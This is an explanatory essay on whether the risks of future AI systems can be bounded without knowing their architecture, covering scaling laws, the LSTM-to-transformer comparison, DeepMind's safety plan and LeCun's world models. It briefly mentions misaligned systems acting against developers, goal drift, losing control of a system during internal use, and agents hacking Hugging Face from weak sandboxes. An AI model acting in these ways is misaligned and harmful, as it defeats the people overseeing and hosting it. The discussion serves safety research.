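# Whether a future AI system's architecture must be known before its risks can be bounded

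## What does it mean to bound the risk of a system nobody has designed yet?

AI safety research studies how AI systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Most of its measurements come from transformers trained on very large amounts of data, the family of designs that includes most large language models. But the gravest risks the field worries about come from future systems, which may not belong to this family. Researchers therefore need to work out how much they can establish about a system before anyone has settled how it will work.

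To bound a risk is to state an upper or lower limit on it, along with the assumptions behind that limit. Whether anyone can do this for an undesigned AI system depends on how much of the design is still open and which part of the risk they want to bound.

### Architecture and paradigm

A model's architecture is what its parts compute and how they connect. A paradigm is a way of building AI systems that includes the architecture, how developers train the systems, what data they use and how the finished systems act, so a paradigm can change while the architecture stays the same.

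Before 2017 the leading architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and computes a new memory state from the previous state and the current word. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer cannot work on these states simultaneously because each requires the one before it, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

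Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. In their architecture, the transformer, each position in a text draws directly on the others through a mechanism called attention. For every position, the model computes a query, compares it with a key at each of the other positions, and turns the matches into weights for averaging the information held at those positions. The model can do this for all positions at once, and the first word of a 500-word passage can influence the last in a single step, whereas a recurrent network would have to pass the information through some 500 states. But because the model compares all pairs of positions, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

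Vaswani and colleagues changed the architecture but left most of the surrounding paradigm in place. They trained their model on a standard set of about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, with an existing optimiser.

Developers did roughly the reverse with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described how it made one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rates this as the clearest documentation of such a recipe, one that Alibaba and Xiaomi have since mirrored. DeepSeek started with its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and simple rules scored each answer for a correct result and the required format. The training procedure then made the model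 more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek did not show the model worked examples of good reasoning at this stage.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and more attempts at other approaches. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through further rounds of training on the same base model. The training method had changed a good deal with almost no change to the architecture.

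Researchers define AI paradigms differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of highly capable AI, defines the current paradigm very broadly. The paradigm includes scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and algorithmic innovations that make both more efficient. It also includes the tools and agents that developers build around a model. By that definition, the transformer and reasoning models both belong to one paradigm, and so would many designs that nobody has thought of yet. Shah and colleagues write that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm displaced the current one. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* instead distinguishes paradigms of artefacts from paradigms of techniques, and examines whether current safety research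 will be able to anticipate more capable systems.

The breadth of the definition matters because "built differently" can mean anything from a rewired network to a machine that does not learn from data. A finding or method transfers if someone established it on one architecture and it also holds on another. A finding may well transfer from the LSTM to the transformer but be useless for a machine that does not learn from data.

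### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Much of the evidence about future systems consists of trends in two quantities, one of which is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Vaswani and colleagues' larger transformer used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which took three and a half days on eight processors. It beat the best earlier system on English-German translation, a combination of several models that had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

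Loss is a model's average prediction error on text, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from training compute, model size or amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such formulas to transformers for all three inputs, and found that the network's shape, for example its depth and width, made little difference. For compute, the general form is:

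L = E + A · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because text is never fully predictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses an E of 1.9 for its language models, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The remaining term, A · C^(−a), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The coefficient A sets the level of that part, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

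The compute needed to reduce loss depends heavily on the exponent. As a hypothetical example, if a is 0.1, halving the removable loss takes about a thousand times more compute (2^10), while if a is 0.2, it takes 32 times more. Suppose a new architecture has the same floor as the old one. If it only has a lower coefficient, it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so a small experiment shows the whole advantage. If it has a higher exponent, the advantage grows with scale, and a small experiment can miss most of it. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found such a difference in speech models, where LSTMs and transformers shared a floor but had different exponents.

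Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − a · log C

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that different experimental regimes can have different slopes. It treats the law as a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits which leave out the floor, as some earlier work did, dramatically underestimate the exponent. If the floor is 2 and the removable loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while compute grows 1,024-fold, the true exponent is 0.1. But the total loss only falls from 3.0 to 2.5, so a fit without a floor gives an exponent of about 0.026. After two more 1,024-fold increases, that fit predicts a loss of 1.74, which is impossible because it is below the floor. Both curves pass through the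 same two measurements and differ only at scales nobody has tried, which are the scales a forecast has to cover.

### Four questions inside the word "risk"

Loss measures how well a model predicts, and a scaling law for loss gives at best a partial answer to one question about risk. There are at least four such questions, and answering them requires different kinds of knowledge.

To forecast how capable the system will be, one needs to know how performance depends on compute, data and method, and how a given loss translates into particular abilities, such as finding a flaw in software.

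When will it arrive? That depends partly on how fast compute and research effort grow, and partly on whether progress comes in large jumps or small steps. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the difference in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019. Suppose that the average wait for some advance is two hundred years. If it comes as a single breakthrough that could happen at any time, the chance is half a percent every year, next year included. If it comes through a great many small steps, the date will fall fairly close to the average, and next year is very unlikely. (The two hundred years are only there for the arithmetic.)

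Safety depends less on the date a design becomes dangerous than on whether the warning time is longer than the preparation time. Warning time is the time between a design becoming visible and becoming dangerous, and preparation time is the time needed to build safeguards for it.

Predicting how a system will fail requires knowing its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of people, most of whom have many "dangerous" capabilities but do not use them dangerously, because of social norms and incentives. Shah and colleagues distinguish several routes to harm. A user may direct the system to do damage; the system may knowingly act against its developer's intent, which they call misalignment; it may cause harm without realising it; or harm may result from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single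 party at fault. A capability forecast describes what is possible along these routes but not which of them a given system would take.

Whether a safeguard will work depends on what it acts on. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, from theft requires only that the system has weights and that somebody can guard them. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests requires a training process that can instil this behaviour and make it last. Even the less demanding safeguards depend on assumptions about design. Shah and colleagues point out that their measures against misuse rest on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised development. If such capabilities arose instead from several interacting components, each easy to reproduce, an attacker could rebuild the protected component without its protections.

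In practice, someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer another. A forecaster may predict the loss of next year's model rather well and have no idea how it will behave when someone gives it access to a bank account. A security team may design a good isolated environment for a system without predicting when the system will exist.

### Estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds

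One can answer a question about a system's risk with an estimate, a lower bound or an upper bound. An estimate is a best guess, and the true risk may be higher or lower. Under stated assumptions, the risk is at least as high as the lower bound and no higher than the upper bound.

Tests of existing models mostly yield lower bounds on what those models can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a model that completes a task has shown it can, but when a model fails, the testers may simply not have found the right way to draw the ability out. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better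 scaffolding (supporting software and a procedure for using it), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% was a valid lower bound, but treating it as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds the same limitation into its mathematical model of testing, in which tests estimate a lower bound.

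Lower bounds are useful for warning of danger. If a model has broken into a computer in a test, its developer needs protections at least strong enough for that. But as Barnett and Thiergart note, the developer also knows that the protections must go further, and the test doesn't show how much further. A decision to train, release or connect a system needs assurance that harm will stay below some tolerable level, and only an upper bound provides it. An estimate is not enough when the harm is severe, because the true value will be above a median estimate half the time.

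A loose upper bound on risk can still be enough to show that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers might argue that a system is safe, uses GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, as its example. Because it is difficult to rule out that later additions such as better scaffolding will make an AI system dangerous, a developer who argues that a system can't do serious harm has to show a large margin of safety.

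Harm can be bounded without bounding capability. For a model with dangerous capabilities, Shah and colleagues propose that the developer stress-test the safeguards and use the results to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The scope of that argument depends on the threat. According to Barnett and Thiergart, an assessment of misuse needs to consider only the abilities that human attackers could extract from a model. A misaligned system acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human tester had found.

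All of this assumes a system that somebody can test. Bounds on a system that nobody has designed have to be inferred from today's models, from general theory, or from limits on what the system will be able to reach and use. AI companies usually watch for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursors might appear at the same time as the dangerous abilities, for instance if some third factor produces both, which would leave no warning time. They add that even a thorough test after training could come too late for a powerful misaligned system, because training it and using it inside the company might already be enough to lose control of it.

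### Three answers

People who work on these problems defend three positions on whether one must know a future system's architecture to bound its risks.

Some hold that a system's architecture must be known before its risks can be bounded. Hanson leans this way, telling AI Impacts that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. Others hold that general arguments suffice, because the most important dangers and limits would be common to any sufficiently capable system. Still others hold that researchers can study regularities in today's systems and expect much of what they learn to hold for systems with different designs.

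## How likely is it that dangerous systems will be built differently from today's?

Anyone who expects findings about today's systems to hold for future ones needs a view of how different the future ones will be. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues make the "current paradigm continuation assumption", that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They adopt it partly for convenience, because they can't plan against risks without some basic model of how developers will build AI. But they also consider the evidence for it solid, at least until about 2030.

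### The argument for continuation

The assumption that dangerous systems will be built within the current paradigm would be false if progress in that paradigm nearly stopped before AI could do severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced it. Shah and colleagues make three claims against each possibility.

They argue against a slowdown on the grounds that past gains came mainly from more compute, more data and more efficient algorithms, and that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years. They cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. A study they rely on examined limits in electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs for each training step, and found that none of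 these would rule out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Their claim that more inputs will keep producing more capability has the least support. It rests on the track record so far and on their view that a sudden end to it would be surprising.

Some researchers argue that the current paradigm's head start in money and expertise makes a replacement less likely. The cost of training the most advanced systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and companies have committed to infrastructure years ahead. The researchers also expect investors to have little reason to fund riskier alternatives that are slower to pay off while current methods keep delivering. They concede that this could reverse, since rising training costs would make a cheaper paradigm more attractive. They know of no alternative that comes close to competing, but they don't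 call these arguments decisive, because the history of science contains many paradigm shifts that few people saw coming.

If progress stalls, much of DeepMind's plan becomes irrelevant, but so does much of the danger. If a new paradigm takes over instead, the danger remains and many of the plans no longer fit it.

### What would count as a new paradigm?

Shah and colleagues give two examples of developments that would violate their assumption. One is a return to systems that make minimal use of learning, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules written by people. The other is mind uploading, or copying a human brain into software. Nearly everything in between involves large-scale learning or search, so it would count as continuation.

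That includes most changes in architecture, such as the transformer's arrival in computer vision. Shah and colleagues recount that transformers overtook the older convolutional networks there only when the training data had grown far beyond the million images of ImageNet, the standard collection. More such changes even seem necessary for their forecast to hold. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 180-fold in five years, and some of that improvement would presumably come from new architectures.

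Because the definition is so broad, the assumption is easier to believe but less useful for safety. DeepMind's plan focuses on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) that acquire their abilities through gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. It favours safeguards that developers can easily add to the existing training process. A new design could satisfy the broad definition and still be poorly suited to those safeguards, so evidence for the broad assumption does not show that the safeguards will suit future systems.

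The head-start argument is also much stronger against some rivals than others. Today's data centres and engineers would be of little use for systems based on hand-written rules or brain scans, but they could serve almost any neural network that trains well on the same chips. The transformer itself became dominant without a new industry behind it. An architecture that replaced it in the same way would inherit most of the existing investment, which would therefore be less of a barrier to the change.

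DeepMind's plan links one danger, goal drift, to a change of architecture. Shah and colleagues describe a system that reasons so powerfully while in use that it revises its own concepts, and its goals shift with them, which could undo what training had instilled. In 2025 they judged that existing systems were well short of this, partly because current architectures give up much of their capacity for long sequential reasoning in order to process whole texts in parallel during training. The necessary reasoning might therefore not appear without "significant architectural innovation", and they leave goal drift to future work. If they are right, a serious risk that their plan does not address could arise from a change that their definition treats as business as usual.

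### How far models have moved since 2017

The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about architecture, so the best evidence comes from models released with their weights and a technical report. Many of these already differ from the 2017 transformer in ways that affect their cost and sometimes what they can do.

The most widespread change is the mixture-of-experts design. In the original transformer, every token passes through all of the network's weights. A mixture-of-experts model keeps attention the same but has many parallel sub-networks in a layer, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token.

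Hybrid models replace some attention layers with linear attention or state-space layers. Instead of comparing all pairs of positions, these layers keep a running summary of fixed size and update it as the model processes the text. Their computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The summary resembles the LSTM's memory, but the newer layers allow much more parallel training. Because a fixed-size summary loses detail, developers usually keep some layers of full attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from 2025, has three linear layers for each layer of full attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the same ratio with a different kind of linear layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models, also from 2025, go further and replace the great majority of attention layers with state-space layers.

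This trend can reverse. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its MiniMax-01 model in January 2025, then returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but its weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear at larger scale.

Most language models produce one token after another, from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and improves many positions at once over several passes. Google showed an experimental model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the start-up Inception Labs sells one called Mercury. Mercury still uses a transformer, so the method of generation has changed more than the architecture. The change in method matters for any safeguard that checks a model's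 output as the model writes it.

All of these models learn from large datasets by gradient descent, and most still predict text. They show that developers will readily replace parts of the transformer when it saves money, but are weaker evidence that they will abandon language models.

### The case for a different design

Yann LeCun thinks developers will have to build AI differently to reach human-like intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He is now executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he argued that large language models are very limited and offer no viable path to such intelligence, above all because they do not understand the physical world (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront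 pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. AMI Labs explains on its website that generative models that learn by predicting what comes next have been very successful with language, but work badly on data from cameras and other sensors because much of it is unpredictable. To predict every pixel of a street scene, for example, a model has to predict how every leaf will move. A JEPA converts its input into a compact internal representation, which can leave out the leaves and keep an approaching car, and learns to predict the representation of what comes next.

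A model that can predict the results of different actions can plan by comparing those results. LeCun made this point in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), where he also dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, had by then raised over $1 billion. He estimated that hundreds of billions of dollars had been invested on the assumption that language models will reach that level.

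*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) shows how far JEPA systems have progressed in controlling robots. Earlier JEPAs usually learned to represent the scene and predict the effects of actions first, and developers added a way to choose actions afterwards. LeWAM learns to predict the next internal state and propose actions at the same time. It can carry out a proposed action directly, or sample several and evaluate them using its predictions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps, while planning 32 times faster. This is rapid progress from a low base, but LeWAM still fails more than half of the long tasks. Because the comparison is only with other JEPAs on robotic tasks, it is weak evidence about whether the approach could compete with language models at general work.

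Not all developers of "world models", systems that predict how an environment will change, follow LeCun. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a transformer for text, images, video and 3D scenes, and the company says the model's performance improves with more training compute. PAN 2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it then reconstructs what an observer would see, so that researchers can check the prediction against reality. A safety researcher preparing for "world models" would therefore have to prepare for several quite different designs.

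LeCun and DeepMind disagree less than it seems. A JEPA learns from large amounts of data and plans by search, so it falls well within DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm. Many JEPAs also use transformers to produce their representations. LeCun agrees that the dominant approach has a head start, and told his Paris audience that no large AI company can risk leaving it, for fear of falling behind. He and DeepMind could both be right if the systems that eventually matter are large learned systems other than language models.

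The views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, illustrate the same ambiguity. Shah and colleagues cite his 2019 essay on why general methods that exploit growing computation are the most effective in the end. Yet in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn to imitate what people write and have no goal in the world by which to tell success from failure. He wants systems that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. Such systems would be very different for safety researchers to study, because a test before release would be less informative about a system that keeps changing afterwards, but DeepMind's definition would cover them too.

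Even if LeCun is right about human-like intelligence, dangerous systems may not need it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are entirely preventable, because the agents did what people had asked of them in badly designed sandboxes (environments meant to isolate them). His argument concerns who was at fault, but the systems that did the damage were agents of the current kind, and what they can do remains an open question whether or not their successors understand physics. Alliancy raises an awkward implication of LeCun's position. If only an intelligence superior to ours could bring the gravest dangers, and language models cannot become one, then the systems to worry about are the world models he wants to build.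 He expects a superior intelligence eventually, though not within three years.

### What other researchers expect

Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, included a survey in its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most tasks). The
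question covered all current approaches, although the title of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models. The report identifies weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events, and AMI Labs promises to provide planning and memory.

The 76% figure is weak evidence about when a dangerous system will appear or what it will look like. About two thirds of the 475 participants came from academia. Participants could choose which topics to answer, so the 76% may be based on fewer than 475 people. Only 31%, for example, answered the questions on embodied AI, which holds that intelligence depends on a body acting in a real environment. They responded in 2025 at the latest, before the current generation of models. The question also didn't specify what "scaling up" excludes. Someone who expects AGI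 to come from a transformer with better memory and a new training method could reasonably have said that scaling alone was unlikely to succeed. DeepMind would call the same prediction continuation, because its definition includes algorithmic innovation.

Some change of architecture is very likely before the most dangerous systems arrive, because developers are already making such changes. A move from predicting text to something like LeCun's design is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that such a design works for general tasks. A system that barely learns seems unlikely.

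### If AI systems do the research

These judgements assume that people choose which designs to pursue. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will increasingly do AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. They expect these systems to work much as human researchers do, by running experiments and improving methods. They do not expect the systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future.

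Automated research would weaken part of the case for expecting the current paradigm to continue. If a company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, existing expertise gives the current paradigm less of an advantage, and a speculative project is easier to justify because it doesn't occupy scarce engineers for years. But compute would still be scarce, and testing a new architecture whose advantage grows with scale requires large, expensive experiments. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up tasks such as implementing experiments and creating datasets first, which would also help developers refine existing designs. So automation may not make a change of architecture much more likely.

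Automating AI research would probably bring a change of architecture sooner. DeepMind's plan assumes that capability will not jump sharply when compute and research effort increase gradually, but it does not limit how much of either can be used in a year. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one, several new architectures could follow one another within months without violating that assumption. Safety researchers would have much less warning of each. Shah and colleagues hope to shorten the time needed to prepare by having AI do safety research as well. They expect safety and capabilities research to speed up at roughly similar rates at first, but find it hard to predict which will benefit more in the longer term.

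## Do scaling laws measured on transformers hold for other architectures?

Developers will very probably change the architecture before the most dangerous systems arrive, yet the scaling laws that forecasters use for language models come mostly from transformers. Anyone who extends such a law into the 2030s assumes either that the transformer will stay or that its successor will follow much the same law. Several groups have compared scaling laws across architectures, and in all of their comparisons loss still falls along a smooth curve when the architecture changes. They disagree about whether the slope stays the same.

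### Why the exponent matters more than the coefficient

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an old method needs to match a new one. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^19, the gain is ten. A method can be an architecture, an optimiser or a way of dividing compute between model size and data.

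When two architectures have the same floor, their scaling laws determine the gain. The old architecture matches the new one when their removable losses are equal:

A_old · C_old^(−a_old) = A_new · C_new^(−a_new)

If both have the same exponent a, solving for the ratio of the two compute budgets gives

C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a)

Compute does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gain is the same at every scale. The gain can still be large. With an exponent of 0.1, an architecture with a 10% higher coefficient needs 2.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But a forecaster can measure the gain once and shift the whole forecast by that factor.

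If the exponents differ, the solution is

C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_old) · C_new^(a_new/a_old − 1)

and the gain depends on compute. A forecaster who measures it in a small experiment and treats it as a constant will make an error that grows with every tenfold increase in scale. For this reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

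### Comparisons in which the exponent barely changed

Early studies suggested that architecture mainly affects the coefficient. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how LSTMs improve with more data. Their exponents for translation were in the same range, 0.25 to 0.3, as those that Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, later found with transformers. (NMT is neural machine translation.)

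Bansal and colleagues also compared architectures directly by training three kinds of English-German translation model, each with about 300 million weights, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. The first was a transformer with separate parts for reading the source sentence and writing its translation, the second was a single-part transformer like the GPT models, and the third was a hybrid in which a transformer read the sentence and an LSTM wrote the translation. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three well, with coefficients between 1.8 and 2.0. These figures imply that, while data is the limiting factor, the hybrid needs about 43% more data than the single-part transformer to reach any given loss.

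This result is narrow because the hybrid is half transformer and the exponent describes improvement with data, not compute. Bansal and colleagues write that they don't know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures. The exponent did fall, from 0.27 to 0.20, when they replaced human translations with ones produced by another model.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, made a much larger comparison between transformers and xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM. They completed 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights, 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of text, and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. At 22 tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient ratio for transformers, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. At every higher ratio at which they fitted both, up to 550 tokens per weight, the two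 exponents differed by no more than 0.002. (Beck and colleagues fitted these curves without a floor, so one cannot compare their exponents with those from fits that include one.)

xLSTM also reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget they tested. Its advantage came from the coefficient and depended on the length of the text. Like the linear layers in hybrid models, an xLSTM layer keeps a memory of fixed size. This leaves more compute for a larger model, and the saving increases with longer passages. The best xLSTM and transformer models for each budget fell close to one shared curve of loss against model size.

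These researchers develop xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. They trained both architectures with a recipe they derived from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured their own design. However, their estimate of how the best transformer size grows with compute closely matches an independent one. Any such bias matters more for the claim that xLSTM is better than for the similarity of the exponents.

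xLSTM shares much of the transformer's design. It can process a whole text in parallel during training, and it alternates its memory layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing attention while keeping much of the rest. Many of the hybrid models released since 2025 make a similar change to some of their layers, so the result is relevant to them. It is weaker evidence about designs that share few parts with the transformer.

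*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay and colleagues, 2022) compares how different architectures improve with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Tay and colleagues' results for mixture-of-experts models as similar to those for ordinary transformers, but noisy.

### The original LSTM and the transformer

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best available test of a larger architectural change, because it actually happened and both architectures can learn the same task. The 2021 study of speech models found different scaling exponents for the two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised) extends the comparison to written language.

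The paper compares transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on the same collection of web text. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight rates at each of 11 sizes. The LSTMs followed strong practice from 2017 and had a single layer, because a second layer made them worse at every scale tested. The researchers also built an "early" transformer by restoring older versions of four components in a modern one: the activation function, the normalisation, the way it encodes word order and the learning-rate schedule.

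With a floor of 1.9 for all three, the researchers fitted these laws to the best results at each budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

- Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- Early transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The modern transformer is the best of the three, although it has the highest coefficient. A coefficient is the reducible loss extrapolated to a budget of one FLOP, which is too small to train any model, so comparing coefficients is informative only when the exponents are equal.

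The early and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent. The early version needed about 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one in the experiments, and would need about twice as much at 10^22 FLOP if both curves are extended that far. Six years of improvements to these parts therefore changed the scaling law much less than the move from the LSTM to the transformer did.

The researchers also measured the gain from each improvement separately. Multiplied together, these gains implied a saving of a factor of 3.55, but the four changes combined saved only a factor of 1.33. A forecaster who multiplies together the published gains from improvements to an architecture could therefore overestimate their combined effect considerably.

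### What a forecaster with only the LSTM law would have got wrong

Suppose a forecaster had the fitted LSTM law but did not know the transformer was coming. The two laws give the following losses, and the last column shows how much compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer. The results are approximate because the published coefficients and exponents are rounded.

| Compute | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss | Compute the LSTM needs to match |
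|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 4.70 | 5.26 | 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP (15 times more) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.68 | 3.23 | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP (about 3,250 times more) |

For the first row, the transformer's removable loss is 86.2 × (10^16)^(−0.093), or 2.80. The LSTM reaches 2.80 when C^0.067 equals 39.7 / 2.80, or 14.2, so C is 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, the transformer's removable loss is 0.775, and the same calculation shows that the LSTM needs 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. Between the two rows, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's by about 2.4.

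The forecaster's timing error would have grown. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has recently, it takes two years to make up a factor of 15 and nearly six to make up a factor of 3,250. The forecaster would have expected a loss of 2.68 nearly six years after there was enough compute to reach it with a transformer.

A small experiment with the new architecture would have helped only a little. If the forecaster had tested a transformer at 10^16 FLOP, found the factor of 15 and applied it at every scale, they would have forecast a loss of 3.01 at 10^22 FLOP. This is closer to the transformer's 2.68 than the original forecast of 3.23, but it still underestimates the transformer's efficiency at that scale by a factor of more than 200.

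The difference in loss is about 0.56 in both rows, so a chart of the two losses would not show the LSTM falling further behind. The compute gap grows because the curves flatten, so each further reduction in loss takes more compute. The LSTM's shortfall also grows as a share of the loss that training can still remove, from 20% to 72%. How much this matters for safety depends on what abilities a given reduction in loss brings.

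The size of the gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP reaches a loss of 3.23, which a transformer can match with about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 340 times less. The factor of 3,250 is larger because it starts from the transformer's lower loss, and the LSTM needs much more compute to reach that loss because its curve is flatter.

Some of the forecast would still have been correct. Loss still followed a power law with the same floor. The LSTM law also still described the minimum performance developers could achieve, because they could always have gone on training LSTMs. An old scaling law can therefore supply a lower bound on future performance for a given amount of compute, but not an upper bound, because it doesn't limit how much better another architecture could be.

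### What this implies for the trend in efficiency

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of historical models that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, the same rate that DeepMind's plan cites. Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a 100-fold gain from small experiments, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements it had not tested.

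They attribute much of the difference to the growing gain from the transformer. They extend their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and reconstruct a 3,360-fold total gain. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from dividing compute better between model size and data, which is a change of paradigm without a change of architecture.

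If this is right, part of the steady trend in efficiency comes from growth in compute. The same change of architecture raises efficiency more with each year's larger compute budgets, even if nobody discovers anything new. In the researchers' example, developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

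A forecaster should therefore be cautious about assuming that the eight-month halving will continue to 2030. It could continue if developers find another architecture with a better exponent, or if other sources of progress, such as better data, make up the difference. Without either, future transformers might be only slightly more efficient than today's, even as their measured gain over the LSTM keeps growing.

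### How reliable the LSTM comparison is

The experiments ran on eight graphics processors over three days. The largest models had 29 million weights and took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train, so the comparison at 10^22 FLOP is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. At that distance, small errors in the exponents have large effects. The researchers report a statistical margin of 0.001 for the LSTM's exponent. If the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, that margin alone means the factor of 3,250 could be anywhere between about 2,400 and 4,500.

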